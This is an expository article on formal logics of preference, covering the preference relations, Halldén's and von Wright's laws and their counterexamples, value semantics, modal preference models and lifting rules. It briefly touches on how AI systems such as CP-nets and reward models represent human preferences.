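# Formal logics of preference and their use in modelling preferences for AI decision systems

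## What does a formal logic of preference describe?

A logic of preference is a formal system for working out what follows from claims such as "she prefers tea to coffee". One obvious consequence is that she does not prefer coffee to tea. Other consequences are disputed, such as whether someone who prefers having p to having q must also prefer going without q to going without p. Logicians have built systems to answer these questions since the 1950s. Economists base utility theory on the same preference relations, and computer scientists adopted them when they needed programs that could act on what a person wants. The logic does not depend on what a person prefers, so someone with strange or self-destructive tastes can still have logically consistent preferences.

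### A comparison that someone makes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. An evaluation concerns value, so "tea has less caffeine than coffee" is not a preference, although it may be a reason for one. The evaluation is subjective because it belongs to a person or a group, such as a committee, and comparative because it compares two things, unlike "tea is good". Logicians use the name "preference logic" whether or not "better than" reflects anyone's wishes, and the relation seems to have the same formal properties in both cases.

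Preference is different from choice, though people easily confuse them. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, which would have let economics avoid talk of mental states. But people have preferences among things they never get to choose between, such as the possible results of a lottery draw. Choices also depend on beliefs. A student, for example, picks a degree partly because of where she thinks it will lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one last apple is left in the fruit basket, but takes the apple when there is an orange as well. If we infer her preferences directly from these choices, we have to conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. The natural solution is to describe her options more finely, so that taking the last piece of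 fruit counts as a different option from taking one of two, but an observer could not tell from her choices alone that this is the right solution.

The dispute about choice bears on whether a machine can have preferences. Philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind deny that it can, though they grant that a machine may behave as if it were choosing from a ranking. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, so they can ascribe one to a machine wherever the best theory of its behaviour requires one. The formal systems apply on either view because they require only a ranking.

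Desire differs from preference in having only one object. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea, so she will typically make herself a cup, or at least feel the urge to. Her desire doesn't rank tea against anything else, and she may desire coffee too. In *Preferences vs. Desires*, Schulz (2015) asks which of the two states is more basic in the mind, and calls the question overlooked. Logicians often take preference as basic and define desire in terms of it, so that wanting p means preferring p to its absence.

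Preferences also differ from welfare. A woman may prefer that her money go to a stranger's hospital treatment rather than to her own holiday, without thinking that this will make her better off. She may also prefer something because she is misinformed about it. Philosophers who base an account of welfare on preferences therefore tend to adjust them first, for instance by counting only the preferences she would have after calm deliberation with full information, though there is no easy way to find out what those would be.

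### Three relations from one

Suppose that Ada has one free evening and four ways to spend it: a concert, a film, a play, or staying at home. She can do only one of them. Logicians usually start from weak preference, where A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B by her lights, and get everything else from it:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. A is better than B.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. The two are equally good.
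- A preferential gap: neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. She does not rank the two, and she does not find them equally good either.

Suppose Ada likes the concert best, finds the film and the play equally good, and puts staying at home last. In symbols, concert ≻ film ∼ play ≻ home. Her friend Ben, given the same options, also puts home last and prefers the film to the play, but he cannot rank the concert against either of them because music and stories give him such different things. This differs from indifference. If the concert were exactly as good to him as both the film and the play, those two would be equally good, but he prefers the film.

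Preferences are complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Ada's preferences are complete, but Ben's are not. Preferences are transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. Both Ada's and Ben's preferences are transitive.

If weak preference (≽) is transitive, strict preference (≻) is transitive too. Suppose that A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then A ≽ B and B ≽ C, so A ≽ C by transitivity. If C ≽ A also held, then C ≽ A and A ≽ B would give C ≽ B, which B ≻ C excludes. So C ≽ A does not hold, and therefore A ≻ C.

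Economists usually assume both conditions, though someone who knows which of five objects she likes best may never have ranked the other four. Logicians name types of ranking according to which of these two conditions, and two others, they meet. A ranking is reflexive if every option is at least as good as itself, and antisymmetric if no two different options tie.

| Type of ranking | Conditions on ≽ | Ties possible? | Gaps possible? |
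|---|---|---|---|
| Preorder | reflexive, transitive | yes | yes |
| Partial order | reflexive, transitive, antisymmetric | no | yes |
| Total preorder | reflexive, transitive, complete | yes | no |
| Linear order | reflexive, transitive, complete, antisymmetric | no | no |

Ada's preferences form a total preorder. Ben's form a preorder, which is also a partial order because he has no ties. A total preorder is like a set of shelves running from worst to best, with each option on exactly one shelf and equally good options on the same shelf. Ben's preferences can't be arranged this way because he doesn't rank the concert against at least one other option.

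### Propositions, worlds and operators

Ada's evening was easy to describe because her options excluded one another. Many things people have preferences about can be true together, so logicians use propositions instead of options to handle them. A proposition is something true or false that a sentence expresses, such as that Ada has a dog.

They also need the notion of a possible world, a complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces it with a woman at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one in her house, which is part of a larger one in her city, and so on until everything is included. That all-inclusive situation is the actual world, and the other possible worlds are ways it might have been instead. In logic, a world can be much simpler. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* lists situations, stages of a process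 and points in a graph among the things now called worlds. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991), an early AI paper on the subject, treats a world as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence in a fixed set of basic sentences. With two basic sentences, "Ada has a dog" and "Ada has a cat", there are four worlds: both, dog only, cat only, and neither.

Logicians commonly identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. The proposition that Ada has a dog is then the set containing the worlds "both" and "dog only". The word "and" corresponds to the overlap of two sets, and "not" to everything outside a set.

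A modal operator is an expression that attaches to a sentence to make a new one, whose truth may depend on what is true in other possible worlds. Suppose that John's only pets are two dogs. "All John's dogs are mammals" and "all John's pets are mammals" are then both true. "Necessarily, all John's dogs are mammals" is also true, but "necessarily, all John's pets are mammals" is false, because John could have kept a canary. In the standard account, "necessarily p", written □p, is true when p is true in every possible world, and "possibly p", written ◇p, is true when p is true in at least one.

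From the 1950s logicians let such operators range over only the worlds "accessible" from the world in question, and the choice of which worlds count as accessible fixes what the operator means. If the accessible worlds are those that fit a person's information, □ becomes an operator for knowledge. For preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains, the accessible worlds are those at least as good as the present one. Suppose that Ada's ranking is dog only ≻ both ≻ cat only ≻ neither, and that she now has only a cat. Then ◇(Ada has no cat) is true, because the world where she has only a dog is at least as good as hers. □(Ada has a dog) is false, because her own world is at least as good as itself and she has no dog in it. If she had both animals, □(Ada has a dog) would be true.

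### Having a dog and having a cat

Suppose Ada says she prefers having a dog to having a cat. Both propositions are true in the world where she has both animals, and her sentence doesn't specify which worlds she is comparing. She may mean that having a dog and no cat would be better than having a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that having both would be better than having just the cat. If she already has a dog, she may mean that she would rather have just the dog than both. Philosophers call a preference "combinative" when the propositions being compared can both be true.

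All three readings are true on the ranking above, but other rankings make only some of them true. If Ada likes having more pets, she might rank both ≻ dog only ≻ cat only ≻ neither. She would still prefer a dog alone to a cat alone, and would still add a dog to a cat, but she would no longer rather have just the dog than both. If she thinks the animals would make each other miserable, her ranking might be dog only ≻ cat only ≻ neither ≻ both, and then she would not add a dog to a cat. The readings are still logically related, because anyone who ranks dog only above both, and both above cat only, must by transitivity rank dog only above cat only.

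Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of the field, considered each of the four worlds Ada might be in. If she has both animals, she would rather lose the cat than the dog. If she has only a dog, she would rather keep it than exchange it for a cat. If she has only a cat, she would rather exchange it for a dog. If she has neither, she would rather get only a dog than only a cat. In every case, she is comparing having only a dog with having only a cat. This reading makes her sentence precise, but it ignores what she thinks about having both. It also becomes harder to apply as the number of basic sentences grows. Once worlds also differ in the size of Ada's flat and the length of her working day, there are many dog-only worlds and many cat-only worlds, and someone has to decide which to compare with which.

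### From Aristotle to AI

In *Topics*, Aristotle gave advice on how to argue that one thing is more desirable than another. Health is more desirable than gymnastics, he wrote, because people want health for itself. He also held that a thing is more desirable if its loss is more objectionable, and that man is better than horse if the best man is better than the best horse. That last rule doesn't help if Ada would most like to have both a dog and a cat, since her best world with a dog is then also her best world with a cat. Complete formal systems came only with Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* in 1957 and von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* in 1963, both of which concentrated on laws that preference statements should obey. Over roughly the same years, Jaakko Hintikka, Arnould Bayart and Saul Kripke developed possible-world semantics, building on work by Rudolf Carnap in 1947.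 From the late 1960s, logicians used rankings of worlds to interpret statements about obligation and, later, preference. AI researchers took up the subject around 1990. Planning programs of the time worked towards goals, and a goal only divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so two plans that both fell short counted as equally bad even if one came close. Doyle and colleagues replaced goals with comparisons and required only a preorder, which can leave some pairs unranked. By 2004, Craig Boutilier and others had developed CP-nets, graphs with tables that store a person's conditional preferences compactly.

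A machine can get human preferences in several ways. Someone may write them down in a formal language, as with a CP-net. A program may elicit them by asking questions. Or developers may train a system on a large number of comparisons in which people mark the better of two outputs. In this last method, a reward is a number that a learning system receives for what it does, and training adjusts the system towards behaviour that receives more reward. A reward model is trained to give an AI system's output a score meant to reflect human preference, and developers can use that score as the reward when no person is there to judge. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so a reward model that gives each output a single score always produces a total preorder. If the outputs were Ben's evenings, the model would have to rank the concert above the film, below it or level with it.

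## Which laws should "better than" obey, and where do they break down?

A reward model gets its ranking from scores. Halldén and von Wright had no scores to start from, so they tried to write down laws that anyone's preferences between propositions should obey. The difficulty came mostly from laws involving "not", "and" and "or", several of which look harmless but have consequences that hardly anyone accepts. In the formulas below, ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", p ∨ q means "p or q or both", → means "if … then", and ↔ means "if and only if".

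### Halldén's two theories

Halldén added two symbols to ordinary propositional logic, one for "better" and one for "equally good". His Theory A, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has eight postulates about these symbols.

| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| p ≻ q → ¬(q ≻ p) | If p is better than q, then q is not better than p. |
| (p ≻ q) ∧ (q ≻ r) → p ≻ r | "Better" is transitive. |
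| p ∼ p | Everything is as good as itself. |
| p ∼ q → q ∼ p | If p is as good as q, then q is as good as p. |
| (p ∼ q) ∧ (q ∼ r) → p ∼ r | "Equally good" is transitive. |
| (p ≻ q) ∧ (q ∼ r) → p ≻ r | Whatever is better than q is better than anything as good as q. |
| p ≻ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p) | p is better than q exactly when p without q is better than q without p. |
| p ∼ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ∼ (q ∧ ¬p) | p is as good as q exactly when p without q is as good as q without p. |

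The last two laws, the expansion laws, are the only ones that require the options to be propositions. They commit us to reading Ada's preference for a dog over a cat as a preference for having a dog but no cat over having a cat but no dog. Halldén also allowed substitution, which means replacing every occurrence of a letter in a theorem with the same formula, whatever that formula is. Most logics have this rule because a law about p is supposed to hold whatever p is. The rule causes many of the problems discussed below.

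Halldén considered two meanings of "equally good". In Theory A, p ∼ q means that p and q compare in the same way with everything else. In Theory B, it means only that neither is better than the other. Theory B keeps the first five postulates and adds contraposition, p ≻ q → ¬q ≻ ¬p, and connectedness, which requires that any two propositions be equally good or one be better than the other. Connectedness rules out a preferential gap like Ben's between the concert and the film.

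Halldén had a method for testing whether a formula is a theorem of Theory B, which works because he allowed no "and" or "or" inside a comparison. One theorem is that if someone doesn't mind whether p is true, and doesn't mind whether q is true, then she does not prefer p to q (in symbols, (p ∼ ¬p) ∧ (q ∼ ¬q) → ¬(p ≻ q)). To test this, suppose she does prefer p to q. Then ¬q ≻ ¬p by contraposition, and since ¬p is as good as p, ¬q ≻ p. But p ≻ q and q ∼ ¬q also give p ≻ ¬q. She can't prefer each to the other, so the formula is a theorem. If steps like these don't settle whether a formula is a theorem, the method splits into cases, one for each way that p and ¬p might compare.

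### Von Wright's five principles

In his 1963 logic, von Wright gave five principles and a procedure that uses them to test any formula about preferences, rather than a list of postulates from which to prove theorems.

- **Asymmetry:** p ≻ q → ¬(q ≻ p). Nobody prefers each of two things to the other.
- **Transitivity:** (p ≻ q) ∧ (q ≻ r) → p ≻ r.
- **Expansion:** p ≻ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (¬p ∧ q). This is Halldén's law again.
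- **Disjunctive distribution:** preferring "p or q" to "r or s" amounts to four preferences, for p over r, p over s, q over r and q over s. In each of them the thing preferred comes without r or s, and the thing it beats comes without p or q. The preference for p over r, for example, is (p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s) ≻ (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r).
- **Amplification:** p ≻ q ↔ ((p ∧ r) ≻ (q ∧ r)) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) ≻ (q ∧ ¬r)), where r is some further proposition. A preference for p over q has to hold both when r is true and when it is false.

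The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly prints the conclusion of the transitivity law as q ≻ r. *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems* (Cvetković, 1994) gives it correctly.

Amplification is the strictest of the five. If Ada would rather have a dog when she has a garden and a cat when she doesn't, she does not prefer a dog to a cat in von Wright's sense.

The formula (p ≻ ¬p) ∧ (¬q ≻ q) → (p ≻ q) illustrates the procedure. If p is having a dog and q is having a cat, the formula means that anyone who prefers having a dog to not having one, and prefers not having a cat to having one, prefers having a dog to having a cat.

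1. Expand each comparison. The two on the left stay as they are, because "p and not not-p" is just p. The conclusion becomes (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (¬p ∧ q).
2. Distribute over "or". There is no "or" inside a comparison, so this step changes nothing.
3. Amplify each comparison by any letter missing from it. Since p ≻ ¬p does not mention q, it splits into (p ∧ q) ≻ (¬p ∧ q) and (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (¬p ∧ ¬q). In the same way ¬q ≻ q splits into (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (p ∧ q) and (¬p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (¬p ∧ q).
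4. Look for a way to make these four comparisons true and the conclusion false.

Every comparison is now between two of Ada's four worlds. The premises include dog only ≻ both and both ≻ cat only, so by transitivity dog only ≻ cat only, which is the conclusion. Step 4 therefore fails, and the formula is a logical truth. This result depends mostly on amplification. If Ada thinks that the animals would make each other miserable, she may want a dog only if she has no cat, and then p ≻ ¬p is false of her.

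### From expansion to contraposition

Halldén made contraposition a postulate of Theory B, but in Theory A it follows from expansion:

1. p ≻ q ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p), by expansion.
2. ¬q ≻ ¬p ↔ (¬q ∧ ¬¬p) ≻ (¬p ∧ ¬¬q), by putting ¬q for p and ¬p for q in line 1.
3. ¬q ≻ ¬p ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p), by removing the double negations and reordering.
4. p ≻ q ↔ ¬q ≻ ¬p, because lines 1 and 3 have the same right-hand side.

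*Preference Logic and Its Measurement-Theoretic Semantics* (Suzuki, 2008) lists contraposition as unprovable in von Wright's logic. This seems to conflict with von Wright's procedure, which expands p ≻ q and ¬q ≻ ¬p into the same comparison.

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa rejected contraposition in 1966 with an example that Cvetković quotes. In their view, the existence of happy Americans is better than the existence of stones, because happy Americans guarantee some pleasure, while stones guarantee neither pleasure nor displeasure. By contraposition, the absence of stones would be better than the absence of happy Americans. But neither absence guarantees any pleasure or displeasure, so they held that neither is better than the other.

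They also attacked expansion directly. Let p be that there are not three happy Greeks, and let q be that there are two unhappy Romans. Then p is better than q, since q guarantees displeasure and p does not. But q without p means there are three happy Greeks and two unhappy Romans, which they judged better than p without q. On their view, expansion also fails from right to left, because stones together with happy Americans are better than neither, but stones are not better than the absence of happy Americans.

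Von Wright wrote in 1972 that complaints about expansion being counterintuitive had not convinced him. On his reading, both sentences about stones compare a situation that has happy Americans and no stones with one that has stones and no happy Americans, so the sentences are equivalent. Chisholm and Sosa were asking what each state of affairs is worth by itself. Their example is a good argument against contraposition as a law of that kind of value, but not against a logic of exchanges.

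Expansion also has a weakness that doesn't depend on any view about value. Someone can sensibly prefer working hard and earning a lot to working hard, but expanding this preference requires a case of working hard and earning a lot without working hard, which is impossible. *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back* (Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson, 2010) takes this example from Sven Ove Hansson and reports the repair he proposed in 1989, which is to use "p without q" where that is possible and plain p where it is not. The comparison is then, correctly, between hard work that pays well and hard work that doesn't.

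But the repair makes contraposition fail in cases like this one. The contrapositive becomes a preference for not working hard over hard work that doesn't pay well. A person who enjoys hard work at any wage has the original preference but not this one.

### Why amplification cannot take every substitution

Von Wright required the r in his amplification law to be a proposition that doesn't already occur in p ≻ q. Suppose we ignore this and put p itself for r. Then p ≻ q holds only if both of these do:

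- (p ∧ p) ≻ (q ∧ p)
- (p ∧ ¬p) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p)

The lower line ranks a contradiction above q without p. Ada could prefer a dog to a cat only if she also thought that both having a dog and not having one was better than having a cat but no dog.

The problem is worse if r is a contradiction. Then p ∧ r and q ∧ r are both contradictions, so p ≻ q implies that one contradiction is better than another. Asymmetry rules that out, so no preference p ≻ q can hold.

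So the letters in von Wright's law have to stand for logically independent propositions. Contraposition can still be derived under this restriction, because ¬q and ¬p are independent if p and q are. But a law that can't be applied to arbitrary formulas is awkward to build a logic on, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason many later systems include von Wright's other four principles but omit amplification. He wanted amplification to hold everything else equal, and modern logics do this by listing in each preference statement what has to stay fixed.

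### Preferences about "or" and "and"

If tea or coffee is at least as good as water, it seems to follow that tea is at least as good as water and that coffee is too. Among the controversial laws that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists are two of this kind, one for "or" on the left and one for "or" on the right:

- (p ∨ q) ≽ r ↔ (p ≽ r) ∧ (q ≽ r)
- p ≽ (q ∨ r) ↔ (p ≽ q) ∧ (p ≽ r)

Add the assumption that every proposition is at least as good as itself, and everything becomes equally good:

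1. p ∨ q ≽ p ∨ q, by reflexivity.
2. p ≽ p ∨ q and q ≽ p ∨ q, by the law for "or" on the left.
3. p ≽ q, from p ≽ p ∨ q by the law for "or" on the right.
4. q ≽ p, from q ≽ p ∨ q in the same way.
5. p ∼ q, whatever p and q are.

The proof uses neither transitivity nor completeness, so giving those up would not help. Bengt Hansson's *Fundamental axioms for preference relations* (1968) proves some consequences of several distribution laws from the systems of Halldén, von Wright, Chisholm and Sosa, and others. Hansson judged these consequences too peculiar to fit what anyone means by preference, and concluded that preference distributes over "or" only in very restricted contexts, if ever.

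Kutschera (1975) gives an example of the problem in *Semantic Analyses of Normative Concepts*. Suppose we judge a proposition by the best world in which it is true. The best world in which I pay my taxes or steal is one in which I pay my taxes, so "I pay my taxes or I steal" is exactly as good as "I pay my taxes". That is odd, but Kutschera thought it was acceptable because it doesn't imply that stealing is as good as paying taxes. It would imply this if we accepted the law for "or" on the left.

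Distribution causes fewer problems for strict preference, which is what von Wright's own law is about. Nothing is better than itself, so the proof cannot start. Defining p ≽ q as "q is not better than p" doesn't restore the collapse either. If r is better than "p or q" exactly when it is better than each of them, then "p or q" is at least as good as r exactly when at least one of them is. Step 2 then gives only that p ≽ p ∨ q or q ≽ p ∨ q, which is not enough to continue the proof.

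Laws about conjunctions also have counterexamples. One of the fourteen optional postulates that Halldén considered for Theory A was p ≻ (q ∧ r) → (p ≻ q) ∧ (p ≻ r). If Ada thinks that a dog and a cat would fight, she may prefer having no pets to having both, but still prefer having just the dog to having no pets. The converse, from separate preferences to a joint one, can also fail. In Cvetković's example, a person prefers winning $100 to winning $70 and to winning $80, but not to winning both smaller prizes, which total $150.

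### Giving propositions values

Arguing from examples leaves it unclear what would have to be true for a given law to hold. Nicholas Rescher gave the first semantics for preference logic in 1966 and 1967, and Van Dalen generalised it in 1974. In Van Dalen's version, a measure m gives each proposition a value, and p ≻ q is true when m(p) is higher than m(q). The values need not be numbers, and some pairs of them may be incomparable. Van Dalen then added conditions on m one at a time and found the axioms that match each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four systems:

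| System | Condition on the values | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| PREFIR | none beyond a partial order | nothing is better than itself; "better" is transitive |
| PREF | logically equivalent propositions have the same value | one may replace a proposition with an equivalent one |
| PREFL | any two different values are comparable | (p ≻ q) ∧ (q ∼ r) → p ≻ r |
| PREFR | values are real numbers, and m(¬p) = −m(p) | contraposition |

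Van Dalen called the weakest semantics "irrational" because it lets someone value "a dog and a cat" differently from "a cat and a dog". He proved that each system is complete, meaning that its axioms yield every formula true under its condition. He also proved that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula is true under that condition.

Rescher's condition m(¬p) = −m(p) validates contraposition. If m(p) > m(q), then −m(q) > −m(p), and so m(¬q) > m(¬p). In the stones example, let happy Americans be worth 5 and stones 0. Under Rescher's condition, the absence of happy Americans is worth −5 and the absence of stones 0, so the absence of stones is better. Chisholm and Sosa would give both absences 0. They disagree with Rescher about whether lacking a good thing is as bad as having it is good.

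Rescher built measures that meet the condition automatically by starting from an "index of merit", #, and defining ⋆(p) = #(p) − #(¬p). Then ⋆(¬p) = #(¬p) − #(p) = −⋆(p), so contraposition always holds for ⋆. Roughly, # measures how good things are when p is true, and ⋆ measures how much difference p makes.

Cvetković notes that none of Rescher's interpretations, including #, agrees with Chisholm and Sosa. Suppose that worlds score 10 if they contain happy Americans and 0 if they don't, that stones make no difference, and that a proposition gets the average score of the worlds in which it is true. "No stones" then scores 5, because half of the stoneless worlds contain happy Americans, while "no happy Americans" scores 0, so "no stones" is better, contrary to Chisholm and Sosa. To get their verdict, we would have to value a state of affairs only by what it guarantees and ignore whatever else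 might accompany it. However, contraposition can fail even with averaging if the worlds are weighted by probability, as in expected utility. In Suzuki's logic of expected utility, contraposition, expansion and distribution are all unprovable.

### Defining "good" from "better"

If values have a zero point, we can define "good" as "worth more than zero". A ranking has no zero point, so philosophers have looked for a substitute.

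Brogan (1919), in *The Fundamental Value Universal*, took "better" as the basic term of value and defined the others from it, though he thought "worse" would have served just as well. On his definition, p is good if it is better than its negation (p ≻ ¬p), and bad if its negation is better (¬p ≻ p). Chisholm and Sosa instead defined good and bad by comparison with indifferent states of affairs, which are neither better nor worse than their negations. On their definition, p is good if it is better than something indifferent, and bad if something indifferent is better than it.

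The definitions disagree about the absence of bad things. It is better that there are no unhappy Romans than that there are some, so the absence of unhappy Romans is good by Brogan's definition. But it guarantees no pleasure, and Chisholm and Sosa would give it the same value as the existence of stones, which is indifferent. They called a state neutral if it has the same value as something indifferent, so the absence of unhappy Romans is neutral. It is not itself indifferent, because it is better than its negation. Given their axioms, everything good by their definition is also good by Brogan's, but not the other way round. Brogan's definition better suits a utilitarian who thinks that preventing misery produces something good, and not merely something less bad.

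If Rescher's condition m(¬p) = −m(p) held, then p would be better than its negation exactly when m(p) is above zero, and indifferent exactly when m(p) is zero. The two definitions would then pick out the same things, as long as something is indifferent. Similarly, Halldén used contraposition in his test to prove that no indifferent state in Theory B is better than another. Chisholm and Sosa had given up contraposition, so they had to add this result as an axiom.

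Their definition also requires that some state of affairs be indifferent. If a theory of value made every state of affairs either better or worse than its negation, nothing would be good under their definition. More generally, Gustafsson (2016) observes in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'* that earlier definitions of this kind rule out some reasonable theories of value by definition. Erik Carlson had offered new definitions that he thought escaped the problem, but Gustafsson argues that they fail too.

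Defining "better" in terms of "good" is no easier than the reverse. In 1982 Johan van Benthem proposed that x is better than y if, when we consider just the two of them, x is good and y is not. One could equally require that y is bad and x is not. But if x is good and y is neither good nor bad, x is better by the first definition but not the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson and Liu suggested in 2014 that meeting either condition should be enough. In *Detaching Betterness From Value* (2023), Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that betterness and goodness are so closely tied, and gives examples meant to show that one thing can be better than another without being good in any sense.

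### Several concepts under one name

By 1972 there was still little agreement on even the basic laws. Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, suggested that this was because logicians had not distinguished between several concepts of preference. Kutschera, who reached a similar view three years later, distinguished between what is better in itself, what is better as things normally turn out, and what has the higher expected value. He warned that when a law seems counterintuitive, the intuition may be about a different concept from the one the law describes.

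Von Wright himself was concerned with what he called holistic preference, which holds when everything else is equal. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Sven Ove Hansson (2009) recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

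Suppose Ada prefers an umbrella to sunglasses when it rains and sunglasses to an umbrella when it is sunny. Neither is holistically preferred, but they aren't equally good either, because a slightly sturdier umbrella would be better than the one she has and still neither better nor worse than the sunglasses. As von Wright stressed, holistic preferences are asymmetric and transitive but don't rank everything in a single order. Theory B, where "neither is better" means "equally good", can't describe Ada's case. Von Wright had partly recognized this in 1963, when he distinguished the weak claim that neither of two things is preferred from the strong claim that neither is preferred under any circumstances.

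For contraposition, the diagnosis works well against Chisholm and Sosa. They were writing about what a state of affairs is worth in itself and he was not, although both sides used the word "intrinsic". By an intrinsic preference von Wright meant one that a person holds without reasons. However, he then offered two definitions of holistic preference, which Cvetković reproduces. In both, we hold the circumstances fixed and compare worlds:

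- p is preferred to q if every world with p and without q is better than every world with q and without p.
- p is preferred to q if some world with p is better than some world with q, and no world with q is better than any world with p.

Von Wright found both definitions reasonable and thought that logic gave no grounds for choosing between them. But whether contraposition holds depends on the choice. Ada's ranking is dog only ≻ both ≻ cat only ≻ neither, so she prefers a dog to a cat on both definitions. On the "every" definition she must also prefer having no cat to having no dog, because this again compares dog only with cat only. On the "some" definition she doesn't have this second preference, because she ranks cat only, a world without a dog, above neither, a world without a cat. So even among holistic preferences there are at least two concepts that obey different laws.

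The collapse caused by distribution disappears once we separate the different meanings of p ≽ q, because the proof requires reflexivity and both distribution laws to hold for the same relation. If p ≽ q means that every p-world is at least as good as every q-world, both distribution laws hold but, as Kutschera points out, reflexivity fails. Having a dog is not at least as good as having a dog in this sense, since some worlds with a dog are worse than others. If we instead compare the best p-worlds with the best q-worlds, reflexivity holds but the law for "or" on the left fails.

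The holistic definitions solve only part of the problem with amplification. They already hold the circumstances fixed, so they need no separate law with a restricted letter. But contradictions still cause trouble. If p is impossible, no world has p without q, so the "every" definition has nothing to compare and makes p better than q and q better than p. The same happens with working hard and earning a lot, so Hansson's repair is still necessary. Von Wright chose to leave out preferences about contradictions and tautologies.

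The diagnosis doesn't help much with "good". Von Wright conceded that defining a good state as one that is holistically preferred to its negation conflicts with several deep-rooted intuitions about value. He thought that a better definition also needs a world without value to compare all the others with, and he drew on G. E. Moore's idea of an empty world. An empty world has no unhappy Romans in it, so on this approach their absence would count as neutral, as Chisholm and Sosa wanted. But a ranking alone doesn't determine which world, if any, has no value.

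## How does a ranking of situations become a preference between propositions?

Von Wright's two definitions of holistic preference both derive a preference between propositions from a ranking of worlds (complete situations), but they obey different laws because they derive it differently. Modal logic lets us state such definitions exactly. It also separates a person's ranking of worlds from the rule for deciding when one set of worlds is better than another.

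### The modal preference model

A modal preference model consists of a set of worlds, a ranking ≽ of those worlds, and a valuation, which lists the worlds where each basic sentence is true. In Ada's case there are four worlds, which she ranks dog only ≻ both ≻ cat only ≻ neither. The valuation pairs "Ada has a dog" with the worlds "dog only" and "both". The ranking only has to be a preorder, so it may leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

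To reason about these models, *Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) uses the operator for "true in some world at least as good as this one", now written ◇≽, and adds two more. The formula ◇≻p means that p is true in some better world, and Ep means that p is true in some world, however good or bad.

The universal modality, Up, means that p is true in every world, and is short for ¬E¬p. Suppose Ada has only a dog. Then ◇≻p is false for every p, because no world is better than hers. E(Ada has no pets) is true in all four worlds.

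The operator ◇≻ can't be defined from ◇≽ and E, even though the relation ≻ is defined from ≽. If there are only two worlds, and exactly the same basic sentences are true in both, including p, then every formula that uses only ◇≽ and E has the same truth value whether the worlds tie or one is better. But ◇≻p is true in the worse world if one is better, and false in both if they tie.

These are the main axioms:

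| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| p → ◇≽p | Every world is at least as good as itself. |
| ◇≽◇≽p → ◇≽p | "At least as good" is transitive. |
| ◇≻p → ◇≽p | A better world is at least as good. |
| ◇≽p → Ep | E covers every world that ◇≽ covers. |
| ◇≽◇≻p → ◇≻p | If y is at least as good as x, and z is better than y, then z is better than x. |
| ◇≻◇≽p → ◇≻p | If y is better than x, and z is at least as good as y, then z is better than x. |
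| q ∧ ◇≽p → ◇≻p ∨ ◇≽(p ∧ ◇≽q) | A world at least as good as this one is either better or tied with it. |

The system also includes ordinary propositional logic and the usual laws of possibility for E. Van Benthem and colleagues proved that it is sound, meaning that everything provable is true in every world of every preference model. They also proved that, like Van Dalen's systems, it is complete, meaning that everything true in all those worlds is provable. Completeness of preferences is a different property, which the axioms don't require.

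Logicians usually prove completeness by building one large model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas. Here that model can contain worlds that are better than themselves, and no formula of the language rules this out. Van Benthem and colleagues therefore replaced each cluster of such worlds with an endless ascending series of copies. The copies satisfy the same formulas as the originals, but no copy is better than itself.

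### Lifting rules

None of these axioms settles whether Ada prefers a dog to a cat. For that we need a preference lifting, a rule that turns a ranking of worlds into a ranking of propositions. Let A and B be the sets of worlds where two propositions are true. The most common rules for A ≽ B are:

- **Every against every:** each A-world is at least as good as each B-world.
- **For each, some:** for each B-world, some A-world is at least as good.
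- **Egli-Milner:** for each B-world, some A-world is at least as good, and each A-world is at least as good as some B-world.
- **Best against best:** the best A-world is at least as good as the best B-world.
- **Worst against worst:** the worst A-world is at least as good as the worst B-world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses one symbol for the for-each-some rule in two opposite directions. One definition requires a match in the first proposition for every world of the second, as here. The other requires a match in the second proposition for every world of the first, which would make the second proposition the better one. In the direction used here, the formula for "p is at least as good as q" is U(q → ◇≽p).

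An example with four worlds, valued 4, 3, 2 and 1, shows how much the preference depends on the rule. Proposition A is true in the worlds valued 4 and 1, and B is true in those valued 3 and 2.

| Rule | A ≽ B? | B ≽ A? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every against every | No, 1 is worse than 3 | No, 3 is worse than 4 | Gap |
| For each, some | Yes, 4 is better than 3 and 2 | No, nothing in B is as good as 4 | A ≻ B |
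| Egli-Milner | No, 1 is worse than 3 and 2 | No, nothing in B is as good as 4 | Gap |
| Best against best | Yes, 4 is better than 3 | No | A ≻ B |
| Worst against worst | No | Yes, 2 is better than 1 | B ≻ A |

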